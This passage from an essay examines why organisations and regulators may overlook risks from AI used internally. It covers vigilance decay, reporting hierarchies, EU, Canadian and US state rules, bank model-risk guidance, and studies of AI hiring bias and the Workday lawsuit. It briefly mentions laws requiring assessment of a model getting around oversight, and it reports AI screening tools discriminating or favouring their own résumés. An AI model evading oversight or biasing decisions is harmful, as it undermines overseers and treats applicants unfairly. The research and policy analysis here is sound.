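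NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam punched a hole in its wing. Foam had also come loose on earlier flights that returned safely. The repetition makes Vaughan's account of NASA more persuasive, but it provides little evidence of how common the process is elsewhere.

### Vigilance without accidents

Vaughan's engineers saw warnings and accepted them, whereas Freudenburg, also a sociologist, studied what happens when there seem to be no warnings. His main case is the *Exxon Valdez*, an oil tanker that hit a well-charted reef off Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. More than 8,000 tankers had used the same port over about 12 years without a catastrophe. Freudenburg suggests that this success helped to cause the accident, through what he calls the atrophy of vigilance.

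He describes several ways this happens. People who have seen nothing go wrong stop concentrating. On the night of the spill, the captain had gone to his cabin, a third mate was in charge, and the Coast Guard staff on duty were not watching their radar. Organisations under pressure to save money also protect what they consider their main work, which is rarely their own safety. The Coast Guard had cut its radar staff at the port from 60 to 36 and lowered the radar's power. The oil companies' pipeline consortium had disbanded its emergency response team in 1982. These cuts are hard to resist because when a safety department prevents every accident, there is no accident to show that it was needed.

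Organisations can also write safety plans without making sure they would work. At least five emergency plans were in force when the Exxon Valdez hit the reef, and all of them depended on equipment being ready and several organisations cooperating smoothly. The barge meant to carry spill equipment was in dry dock. According to Freudenburg, the only effective response in the first days came from local fishermen, who found floating barriers in Norway and had them flown over. An organisation with a written plan for switching off a faulty AI agent may likewise feel prepared even though nobody has ever tried the plan.

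The port's clean record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. By the rule of three, 12 years without a catastrophe exclude only rates above 3/12 per year, or about one every four years. Nobody would have cut the radar staff if they had expected disasters that often, yet the record could not rule out that rate. The same record sounds much more reassuring when it is described as 8,000 safe passages rather than 12 years.

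Freudenburg proposed the atrophy of vigilance as a likely pattern but did not measure it. His sawtooth diagram shows vigilance jumping after an accident, wearing away, and jumping again after the next one. He based the idea on organisations that had disasters, so it cannot show how many others stayed alert through long quiet periods or relaxed without coming to harm. *Freudenburg Beyond Borders* (2013) extends the idea to the failures that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that case also ended in disaster, so it has the same limitation.

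Freudenburg mentions aircraft carriers as an exception. They avoid errors rather well, and the limited research on them suggests that people do better when their work forces them to stay attentive, even if it also makes them considerably tense. Watching a machine that nearly always works doesn't force people to stay attentive. Some of the Alaskan cuts were also made because of falling revenue rather than complacency. When oil prices crashed in 1986, the state had less money and put its environmental agency on a four-day week.

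Health researcher David Bates said at a workshop in June 2024 that he expected people to oversee AI less closely as it became more accurate, according to the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025). Suppose that an AI tool makes errors in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch 80% of them, so that 100 errors in 10,000 cases get through. A better version makes errors in only 1% of cases, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch 20% of them, so 80 errors get through. The tool makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get through has fallen by only 20%. If the reviewers caught none, 100 errors would get through, as many as before.

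Freudenburg's sawtooth also suggests why vigilance might decline more with internal AI than with public AI. Only an accident that somebody notices can restore vigilance, and an internal tool's errors more often go unnoticed. Organisations can make this worse. At the same workshop, the psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for having no accidents may lead them not to report the ones they have.

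### What reaches the top

The salience premise holds that internal use draws little attention from leaders. Freudenburg provides a simple way to see how this could happen even when nobody conceals anything. Suppose that what each person knows about a problem has a correlation of 0.7 with what that person's supervisor knows. Across n steps in the hierarchy, the correlation falls to

0.7ⁿ.

The figure falls to 0.49 after two steps in the hierarchy, 0.24 after four and 0.08 after seven. If an engineer who works with an AI tool is four steps below the chief executive, the chief executive's view of the tool's problems bears little relation to the engineer's.

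The figure of 0.7 is an assumption, which Freudenburg calls relatively generous. Multiplying is correct only if each supervisor learns about the problem solely from the person directly below. Chief executives can also learn about problems with a public product from newspapers and customers. For an internal tool they may have only the reporting chain, in which case the calculation describes internal AI better than public AI.

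People also filter what they pass on. Freudenburg argues that they filter bad news most when the available solutions are unwelcome, such as delaying a launch or redesigning a part. Warning of something that will probably not happen is also awkward. An employee who says an AI agent has a 30% chance of deleting important files this year will most likely look like an alarmist by December. Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, told the National Academies' workshop that steep hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative stop people from raising safety concerns.

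Senior people may not realise how much they are missing. In Riabacke's interviews, managers near the top of the Swedish companies were more likely than middle managers to describe decision-making as decentralised. One middle manager said that many colleagues were afraid of decisions that "daddy" might dislike.

Sometimes staff report no risk to their managers because none of them has all the relevant information. In 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The airline's navigation staff had changed the destination coordinates in the aircraft's computer, but the pilot still had the old ones from his briefing. Freudenburg uses the case to show how a division of labour can leave a gap that is nobody's job to close. The same gap exists with an applicant-ranking tool if the vendor updates the model, the IT department installs the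 update and the recruiters keep interpreting the scores as before.

The MIT Center for Information Systems Research found similar gaps when it interviewed 62 data and technology executives about generative AI. The researchers separate embedded risks from enacted ones (Stackpole, *Where to look for generative AI risks*). Embedded risks come with the model an organisation adopts, such as flaws in its training data or changes after a vendor's update, and the organisation cannot fully control them. Enacted risks come from the organisation's own choices, such as the instructions and permissions it gives an AI agent. Organisations that give agents access to many tools and data sources can quickly lose track of where data goes and what the agents decide. They may also authorise agents to do more and more without adding oversight, which the researchers call autonomy creep.

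A personnel department can decide whether its AI may see executives' salaries, but not what biases the model picked up from millions of old job advertisements. If managers take their power over permissions as proof that they control the tool, they will overrate their control most where the tool's behaviour depends most on the vendor.

### Surveys of organisations that use AI

Surveys can test whether leaders and staff differ in what they know about AI. In a survey published by Protiviti, a consultancy that sells AI governance services, 45% of IT leaders but only 30% of senior executives and board members thought AI had significantly increased cyber risk. Protiviti's *No AI visibility, no confidence* presents this as a gap in perception that leaves companies exposed.

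Protiviti asked how far AI had affected the sophistication and frequency of cyberattacks on the organisation, such as deepfakes and automated phishing. A director who thinks criminals have gained little from AI may still be very worried about the AI in the company's own payroll department. The result is therefore evidence about how perceived danger varies with seniority, but not direct evidence about internal AI.

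Even as evidence about seniority, the gap between IT leaders and directors has several possible explanations. IT leaders deal with the attacks, so they may know more about them. They also ask for security budgets, so they have a reason to stress the threat. Directors may be comparing AI with dangers that IT leaders don't handle, such as a recession. Neither figure comes with a benchmark, so the directors' 30% could be closer to the truth than the IT leaders' 45%. The size of the gap also depends on how many people responded. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 28 points. With 500 in each, it would run from about 9 to 21.

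Protiviti also reports that almost half of large companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue, admitted they did not fully know which AI tools their employees used. Roughly two-thirds of all companies said that employees had used AI without proper oversight. Large companies have more money for monitoring, but they also have more divisions that adopt tools separately. A company can also end up using AI without deciding to adopt it, when a supplier adds it to software the company already uses.

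These answers support the salience premise better than the question about cyberattacks does, because a company cannot pay attention to tools it doesn't know it has. They probably understate the problem, since managers who claim to know every tool cannot count the ones they have never heard of, and a company that admits to a gap may have looked harder than one that reports none. Network records would show the size of the gap. If an IT department lists 12 AI services and the records show staff using 30, its list covers 40% of them.

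Protiviti also reports that the 41% of companies with a formal framework for governing AI had better visibility and more confidence in their controls. It recommends such frameworks, and they may well help. A list of approved tools and named owners is a sensible place to start. But companies would also be more confident if a framework mainly made them feel more in control. Protiviti does not report how often anyone tested the controls or how many errors the tests found, so its figures cannot show whether the confidence was justified.

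An organisation could make that comparison itself by asking the manager responsible for an AI tool what share of the tool's errors the reviewers catch, then slipping 50 known errors into the reviewers' normal work. If the manager says 90% and the reviewers find 30 of the 50, they have caught 60%, and allowing for chance the true figure is probably between about 46% and 74%. The manager would be clearly overconfident. Repeating the exercise with a public system would show whether the overconfidence is greater for internal use, as the explanation from risk perception predicts.

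Neither Protiviti nor the MIT researchers report the direct test, in which the same people rate the risk of one AI system for both internal and external use. The test would work best if it included both leaders and ordinary users and measured behaviour as well as ratings. For example, a firm's records might show that it spent nine hours testing its public chatbot for every hour it spent testing its applicant-ranking tool. If its managers rated the two systems as equally dangerous, a belief that the internal tool was safer would be unlikely to explain the difference in testing. Inattention or incentives would be more likely causes.

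## What laws and policies assume about internal use

If the salience premise holds for people who write laws and official policies, their rules should often overlook internal use. But a gap in the rules is weak evidence that anyone thought internal use was safe, because drafters also leave things out for other reasons, which some of them state.

Canada's federal rules on automated decisions exempt research and experiments so that the rules "do not unduly burden researchers", according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The rules also do not cover the tax agency, because the law that created the agency puts it outside their scope. Kwon and Casper write that developers also have legitimate fears about trade secrecy when disclosing how they build and test their models, since the details could leak to competitors or be released under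 transparency laws.

When drafters often have other reasons to leave internal use out of a law, a law that covers it is better evidence of what they believed than a law that omits it. Suppose, using invented figures, that drafters who think internal use is safe omit it 90% of the time, and that drafters who think it dangerous still omit it 60% of the time, because it is hard to police or beyond their powers. A reader who starts out thinking the two kinds of drafter equally likely would raise the chance that the drafter thought internal use safe from 50% to only 60% if the law omits it, but would lower it to 20% if the law covers it.

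### Canada's rules on automated decisions

When Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, it applied only to services for people outside the government, such as employment insurance and passports. The government later extended it to internal uses. The directive governs software that makes or supports decisions about someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments have to publish an assessment of the system's likely impact, test its data for bias and give people a way to challenge the result.

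The directive treated hiring as an internal service, so it protected people when a program helped decide whether they got a passport, but not when one helped decide whether they got a government job. A mistake in such an "internal" system would harm someone outside the organisation, as it would with the invented retail chain's applicant-ranking tool.

Three members of the government's AI policy staff, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, made the case for changing this in a consultation report, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. Journalists had reported that automated systems shortlisted candidates for executive posts during a campaign to make the senior civil service more diverse. Ministers' offices, academics and journalists had also complained about the directive's scope, and New York City, Illinois and Maryland had passed laws on AI in hiring. Bitar and colleagues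 argued that biased, inaccurate or opaque tools could undermine fair hiring, and that leaving them out of the directive could damage public trust. They thought the danger could remain even with a human decision-maker, because people tend to treat a computer's output as objective.

This history fits the salience premise fairly well, since news stories helped prompt the change, but it doesn't show that the original drafters thought internal AI was safe. Bitar and colleagues write only that the directive wasn't designed to address risks to people inside the civil service. The directive belongs to a wider policy on government services, so its drafters may simply have been thinking of the public.

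The draft in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* made a small change in wording so that the Directive on Automated Decision-Making would apply to "external or internal services". The new scope took effect on 25 April 2023, and the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) gave departments six months to adapt new systems and a year to adapt existing ones. The directive now covers internal systems whose output contributes to a decision about somebody's rights or interests, such as a program that screens résumés. It does not cover a spam filter or a program that summarises a news article for colleagues.

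Even where a rule covers a use, officials may pay it little attention. By the time of the review, departments had published only five impact assessments. Bitar and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had diverted staff, that the directive exempted older systems, and that many institutions may not have known about it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is what people use, and it combines a model (the trained program) with an interface and often with access to files or tools. The Act applies to a system once a company puts it into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A German insurer that builds an AI system for its own claims staff therefore seems to fall under the Act. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues for this reading but calls the question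 open, because the Act never explicitly mentions internal deployment.

The Act classifies several personnel uses of AI as high-risk even though they are internal. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and monitoring how people work (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission gives as one example a program that scores applicants' answers and ranks them to determine who gets an interview, which is very close to the retail chain's tool.

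These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. A private firm's tool that is already in use by then is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. For systems meant for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards, without which companies could not be sure how to show compliance. The same extension covers AI in education, policing and credit, so the delay is not evidence that lawmakers had come to see hiring tools as harmless.

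The rules for models come closer to assuming that internal use is safe. Under Recital 97, the usual duties do not apply to a company that uses its own general-purpose model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. (A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles.) But according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties always apply to models with systemic risk, which are roughly those as capable as the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the presumed threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ computing operations in training.

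The exemption also has a sensible basis. Recital 97 distinguishes internal uses by who they could harm, which is more precise than treating them all as safe. A model that only takes the minutes of staff meetings qualifies, but if it also ranks job applicants, it affects their rights and the exemption no longer applies.

It is harder to tell whether the duties apply when an AI developer uses a model to write software for its next model. That work is arguably essential to a future product, and the European Commission regards internal use that is essential to a product as placing the model on the market, which triggers the duties. But Recital 97 also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, and the developer could describe the same work that way.

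Pistillo replies that a model doing useful work inside a company is usually part of a system with access to code and computers. Under Recital 97, the model also counts as being on the market once the company puts that system into service. The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but he considers this exemption narrow because the Act treats research aimed at products differently. He also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be perverse, because the Act would then apply to a developer's weaker internal systems but not to its strongest.

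Pistillo's reading is persuasive, though the phrase "in the Union" may let a company avoid part of the Act by using a model only in its American offices. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Developers have had more reason to care how the Act is interpreted since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the rules on models.

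### State laws in the United States

AI laws in California and New York explicitly mention internal use. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also review these assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it "extensively internally".

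New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months |
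| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Must developers register with the state? | No | Yes, every two years |
| Does the law protect staff who raise concerns? | Yes | No |

Most of these details come from Kwon and Casper. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that a Californian developer can replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing. In both states, incident reports must indicate whether the incident involved internal use.

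Lawmakers are unlikely to have written these duties if they thought internal use was harmless. But the two laws are not independent evidence, because New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks as identical.

Both laws still leave internal use less visible than external use. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, but it sends its summaries of internal risk to a state office in confidence. Although there are good reasons for this secrecy, it means journalists and the public will continue to hear mainly about released models. The officials who receive the summaries may become much more aware of internal use than anyone else outside the companies.

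SB 53 also does not set a minimum level of safety for internal use. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers need only describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply by honestly describing a weak process. The law does not cover an ordinary company whose applicant-ranking tool treats thousands of people unfairly.

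Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, signed in July 2026 and in force from the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If those audits extend to internal use, they would give somebody outside the company a way to check its account. Kwon and Casper found no such check in California or New York.

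### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps, which they call scope ambiguity, static compliance and information asymmetry.

Scope ambiguity arises when a developer cannot tell whether a rule covers its internal systems, or when a definition excludes them. The federal bill would require developers to give officials code, training data and models on request. It would also ban them from deploying AI that does not comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company. If a developer trained a very large model and used it only to automate its own research, it might have to give the government information, but the ban would not apply. The state laws have a smaller scope problem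 because neither defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results.

Static compliance means that developers assess a system at set times while it keeps changing. A public product tends to have distinct versions because customers need it to be stable, but staff can retrain an internal system or connect it to new tools on any day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the developer judged each change to be minor, it has nothing to disclose.

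A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each working day's changes make the system 1% better on some measure of ability, and that the developer reports only single changes of 10% or more. After 60 working days, or about three months, the system scores

1.01⁶⁰ ≈ 1.8

times as high as when the developer assessed it, and no change was large enough to report. NASA's engineers made the same mistake, on Vaughan's account, when they compared new damage with the damage they had last accepted. If the developer instead compared each version with the one it last assessed, it would have to report on the tenth day.

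The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with this problem better because it names events that can require an updated report, such as giving a model additional tools. But the developer still decides whether a change is material.

Information asymmetry means that the company knows what it runs internally and the regulator does not. Under the federal bill, officials could demand a model's code, but only from a developer they knew about, and they would have no reason to ask about a model that no outsider uses. New York's register will list developers but not their internal systems. In the EU, developers write detailed reports on models they place on the market, but for purely internal models, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety process.

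Like METR, Kwon and Casper trace the problem to the way companies and regulators treat ordinary products, which assumes that development ends before use begins. As the salience premise would predict, someone who adapts rules written for toys or medicines may overlook internal use without ever having judged it safe. But Kwon and Casper also explain why rules for internal use are hard to write even for someone who does consider it. An AI system that speeds up research is doing real work while it is still being developed, so a strict rule could burden ordinary experiments and a loose one would be easy to evade.

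Developers can also write their own assumptions into the rules. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice define their own risk tiers, and Kwon and Casper warn that this could let them class internal environments as less risky and apply weaker safeguards there. If a developer's managers overrate their control over internal systems, that misjudgement could end up in the document regulators use to check the developer.

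### Developers' own frameworks

The main AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which show that they have considered at least one danger of internal use. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each set thresholds, quoted by Pistillo, for AI that does AI research. OpenAI's concerned a system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that improves the system itself. Anthropic had one threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, and another for a model that could dramatically speed up progress. Google had one for AI progress becoming substantially faster than in the past, and another for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams at a similar cost.

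These thresholds would make little sense unless a model could be dangerous before release, because a model that can replace a developer's researchers is most useful to the developer. They were not remote in late 2025, when Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 could not do the junior researcher's whole job, but that models with better supporting software might not be very far from it.

A threshold specifies a capability, but does not ensure that the developer tests for it in time. If a developer used a model internally for half a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and tested its research ability only just before release, the model could have been speeding up the company's research throughout that period. Timing and scope therefore matter as much as the list of dangers. OpenAI did not describe separate protections for internal use until November 2026, after incidents involving its own models.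 Developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute also showed that companies with similar thresholds can have very different rules about when staff may start using a model.

Outsiders can compare these practices only if developers describe them. In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose four kinds of information about the models they use internally: what the models can do, how staff use them, which safety measures apply, and who governs their use. For each, they analyse the benefits and risks of disclosure and consider ways to reduce the risks. Developers could apply the proposal to both public documents about their models and the private reports that California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice require.

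Each kind of information is hard to interpret without the others. Suppose a developer discloses that an internal model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The danger may be modest if five researchers use the model on isolated computers, but it is much greater if the model runs all day with permission to change the company's code. A report on capabilities alone would look the same in both cases, so officials could easily overestimate the risk in one and underestimate it in the other.

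Disclosure draws attention to internal use, but a regulator who receives only the company's own summary cannot tell whether it is accurate. Kwon and Casper suggest also requiring the underlying test data. They mention continuous records that auditors can inspect, and duties that begin when the company relies on a system's work, whatever label it uses. Regulators in other industries already do similar things. For example, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and bank supervisors have long reviewed banks' internal models.

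### How bank supervisors treat internal models

American bank supervisors have treated a bank's own models as a source of risk since at least 2011. The Federal Reserve issued guidance on "model risk" in April 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A model in this sense is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. A bank can lose a great deal of money by trusting a bad model, even if customers never see it.

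The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which accompanied the 2026 letter, describes keeping an inventory of models as common industry practice. The inventory covers the models a bank is using or developing, with enough information to understand their individual and combined risks. The combined risk can be larger than it looks because several models may rely on the same data or assumption and fail at once. An inventory would also help the many large companies that told Protiviti they had lost track of their employees' AI tools.

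The bank then checks a model more closely when more business depends on its output or the output has a more important use. The guidance does not treat a model as safer if only employees use it. A minor model still belongs in the inventory, since staff may later rely on it for something important.

Validation tests whether a model works and where it stops working, normally before the model is first used. Reviewers examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its estimates with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, chance alone would typically move the number by about 14, so the model is probably wrong, unless something like a recession hit many borrowers at once.

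The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get things changed. This directly counters felt control, because it does not leave the judgement to people who built the model or enjoy using it. Internal audit then checks that the whole process is rigorous, usually without repeating the validation. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the seller keeps the code secret, so a bank should not assume that its vendor has checked them.

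Bank supervision shows that people can learn to treat internal systems as dangerous, but banking is a favourable case. The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and loan losses eventually appear in a bank's accounts. A retail chain, by contrast, may never discover that it rejected a good job applicant. Banks also cannot observe whether someone they refused a loan would have repaid it, so a model that wrongly refuses creditworthy people could seem sound when the bank looks only at the loans it made.

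The 2026 revision also limits the guidance's effect. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against illegal or unsound practices. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents the supervisors withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering.

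A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, supervisors tell banks to choose suitable controls for tools that the guidance leaves out, so they evidently thought these tools could cause harm. A bank that estimates credit risk with a conventional statistical model therefore has several pages of guidance on how to check it, but a bank that gives the same job to an AI agent has only one sentence in a footnote.

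## AI in personnel, legal and control functions

American bank supervisors assume that a model can do damage even if only a bank's own employees use it. Testing that assumption for AI in ordinary offices requires records of actual harm, and the fullest come from recruitment, legal work and the departments that look for errors and fraud. In each of these, employees use the AI, and the organisation relies on an employee to catch the AI's mistakes, many of which harm people outside the organisation. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends a good deal on how well employees catch those mistakes.

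### Recruiters who feel in control

Recruiters use AI to write job advertisements, rank applications and summarise interviews. Mistakes mostly harm applicants, and the EU lists such tools as high-risk even though only staff operate them.

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who had used generative AI in hiring, most of them recruiters. Nearly all were sure they made the decisions themselves, but many rarely checked what the AI gave them. One used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, and said she could "almost blindly" send those people on to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she told it. Another did not double-check which applicants her AI filter removed. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager and said people very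 seldom went back to the transcripts.

The first recruiter seems to equate being responsible for a decision with controlling it. Under her procedure, the interviewer will probably notice if the agent approves a poor candidate, but nobody will find out that it turned down a good one unless somebody goes back through the rejections.

Some recruiters also let AI write the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide. Even an interviewer who ignores the AI's opinion of a candidate may still be applying standards the AI set.

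This is fairly direct evidence for the control premise, at least among staff. Many interviewees felt in control of AI they had not chosen to use, since their employers asked for it or they feared falling behind. In Nordgren and colleagues' experiments, people saw less danger when they had control without volition. But Surati and colleagues did not ask how dangerous people thought their tools were or measure how often the tools went wrong. They also approached 560 people to get most of their 22 participants, who may not be typical. AI probably helped one participant, who described being reluctant to consider an applicant whom a colleague knew, but hiring the applicant after ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well in a test.

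### Mistakes that a recruiter would have to catch

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated résumé screening and found that some AI systems discriminated substantially by sex and race, especially against Black men. AI systems can also favour applicants for reasons unrelated to the groups that discrimination law protects. Xu and Li (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models favour résumés they wrote themselves over equally good ones by people or other models. In their simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If applicants who wrote their own had a 20% chance, those who used the employer's model would have a chance of about 25% to 32%. Applicants don't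 usually know which model the employer uses, and recruiters don't know which one an applicant used, so neither is likely to notice the bias.

Some tests find no bias. Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, changed the names in an Indian dataset to suggest a different gender, caste or region, and this had no statistically significant effect on the AI's evaluations. Such results depend on the model, the job and the groups compared, so an employer can't learn much about its own tool without testing it.

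Amazon's engineers tested an experimental hiring tool and found that it marked down women's résumés because it had learned from a decade of applications that came mostly from men. The company abandoned the project, and the story became public only when Reuters reported it in 2018. The case is now a standard example of AI bias, but it is also an example of an organisation finding a fault in an internal system by itself.

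### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether a human reviewer removes an AI's racial bias. They recruited 575 people online in the United States, gave each four hiring tasks, and had usable data from 528. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and memberships that signalled their race. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. The researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose him, along with some that had a technical error, which left 1,526 tasks.

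Participants had to pick three of four good candidates, so one group always made up the majority of their picks. Without bias, White candidates should be in the majority about half the time.

Participants completed the first task without AI advice. In the other three, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers wrote these recommendations to control the bias exactly, but based the moderate level on the behaviour of three real language models. For half the participants who saw biased advice, the bias ran opposite to the usual pattern.

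| AI's advice | High-status jobs: AI favours White candidates | High-status jobs: people do | Low-status jobs: AI favours White candidates | Low-status jobs: people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
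| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from them. When the bias was severe, people resisted slightly. For high-status jobs, severe bias in favour of White candidates would have raised those candidates' share from 49% to 100% if people had followed the AI completely, but it rose to 90%. Human review therefore removed about a fifth of the severe bias and no detectable part of the moderate bias, which is the kind that real models have.

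Some participants followed the AI even though they had a low opinion of it. Among those who called its recommendations poor, severe AI bias against White candidates for high-status jobs made participants about 45 percentage points less likely to select a majority of White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Both findings come from exploratory analyses.

Participants arguably had no good reason to resist the AI's advice. The four candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice did the imaginary employer no harm, and it saved effort for people earning $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. Recruiters with more time and something at stake might do better, particularly if the AI preferred a worse candidate.

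But a real recruiter would face much the same difficulty, because the bias shows only across many shortlists. A single shortlist with two White candidates and one Black candidate is not a mistake in itself. If an AI favours White candidates in 74% of shortlists when 50% would be fair, a recruiter would need to record about 32 shortlists to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. A manager who fills three posts a year would need more than a decade to record that many. The personnel department could do the same calculation in a month if it kept the data.

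In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. If their reviewers mirror the AI's biases as the study's participants did, human review is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept an algorithm once they can adjust it slightly, which suggests that human review may still make staff comfortable with the tool.

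The university also reports that bias fell by 13% when people took a test of their unconscious associations before choosing. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people follow the AI. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. When the candidates were White and Asian, the gap between high-status and low-status jobs narrowed because people chose Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs.

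### A hiring system that seems to have worked

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a field experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later.

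In this experiment the AI collected information but did not recommend anyone. Recruiters could judge the interview themselves and also had the applicant's score on a standard test. The firm would also have noticed a bad result, because it compared the AI with recruiters doing the same job and kept track of the people it hired. Retention is an incomplete measure because it leaves out applicants the firm wrongly rejected. But because interviewers were assigned at random, many wrongful rejections in one group would probably have shown up as fewer offers.

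### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its software rejected his job applications. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The case also concerns who is responsible for an error when a vendor builds a tool and an employer uses it internally. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

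In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, published by Law360, reports that in June 2026 she also kept the claims under California law because Workday is headquartered there. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, which Workday says could include millions of people.

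Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday responded on 10 November by asking the judge to refuse the nationwide classes and break up the age group. The company argues that employers choose whether to switch on its AI features and whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

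The plaintiffs' statements in the Workday case cover 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says applicants report the same outcomes from both groups, either a rejection or no reply. That may help Workday in court, because it suggests that many of the plaintiffs have no complaint against the AI. It also means that rejected applicants, who have the strongest reason to complain, can't tell whether AI was involved.

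An organisation's records may not show whether its tool is biased. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. An employer with the same records could not check its own tool for age bias.

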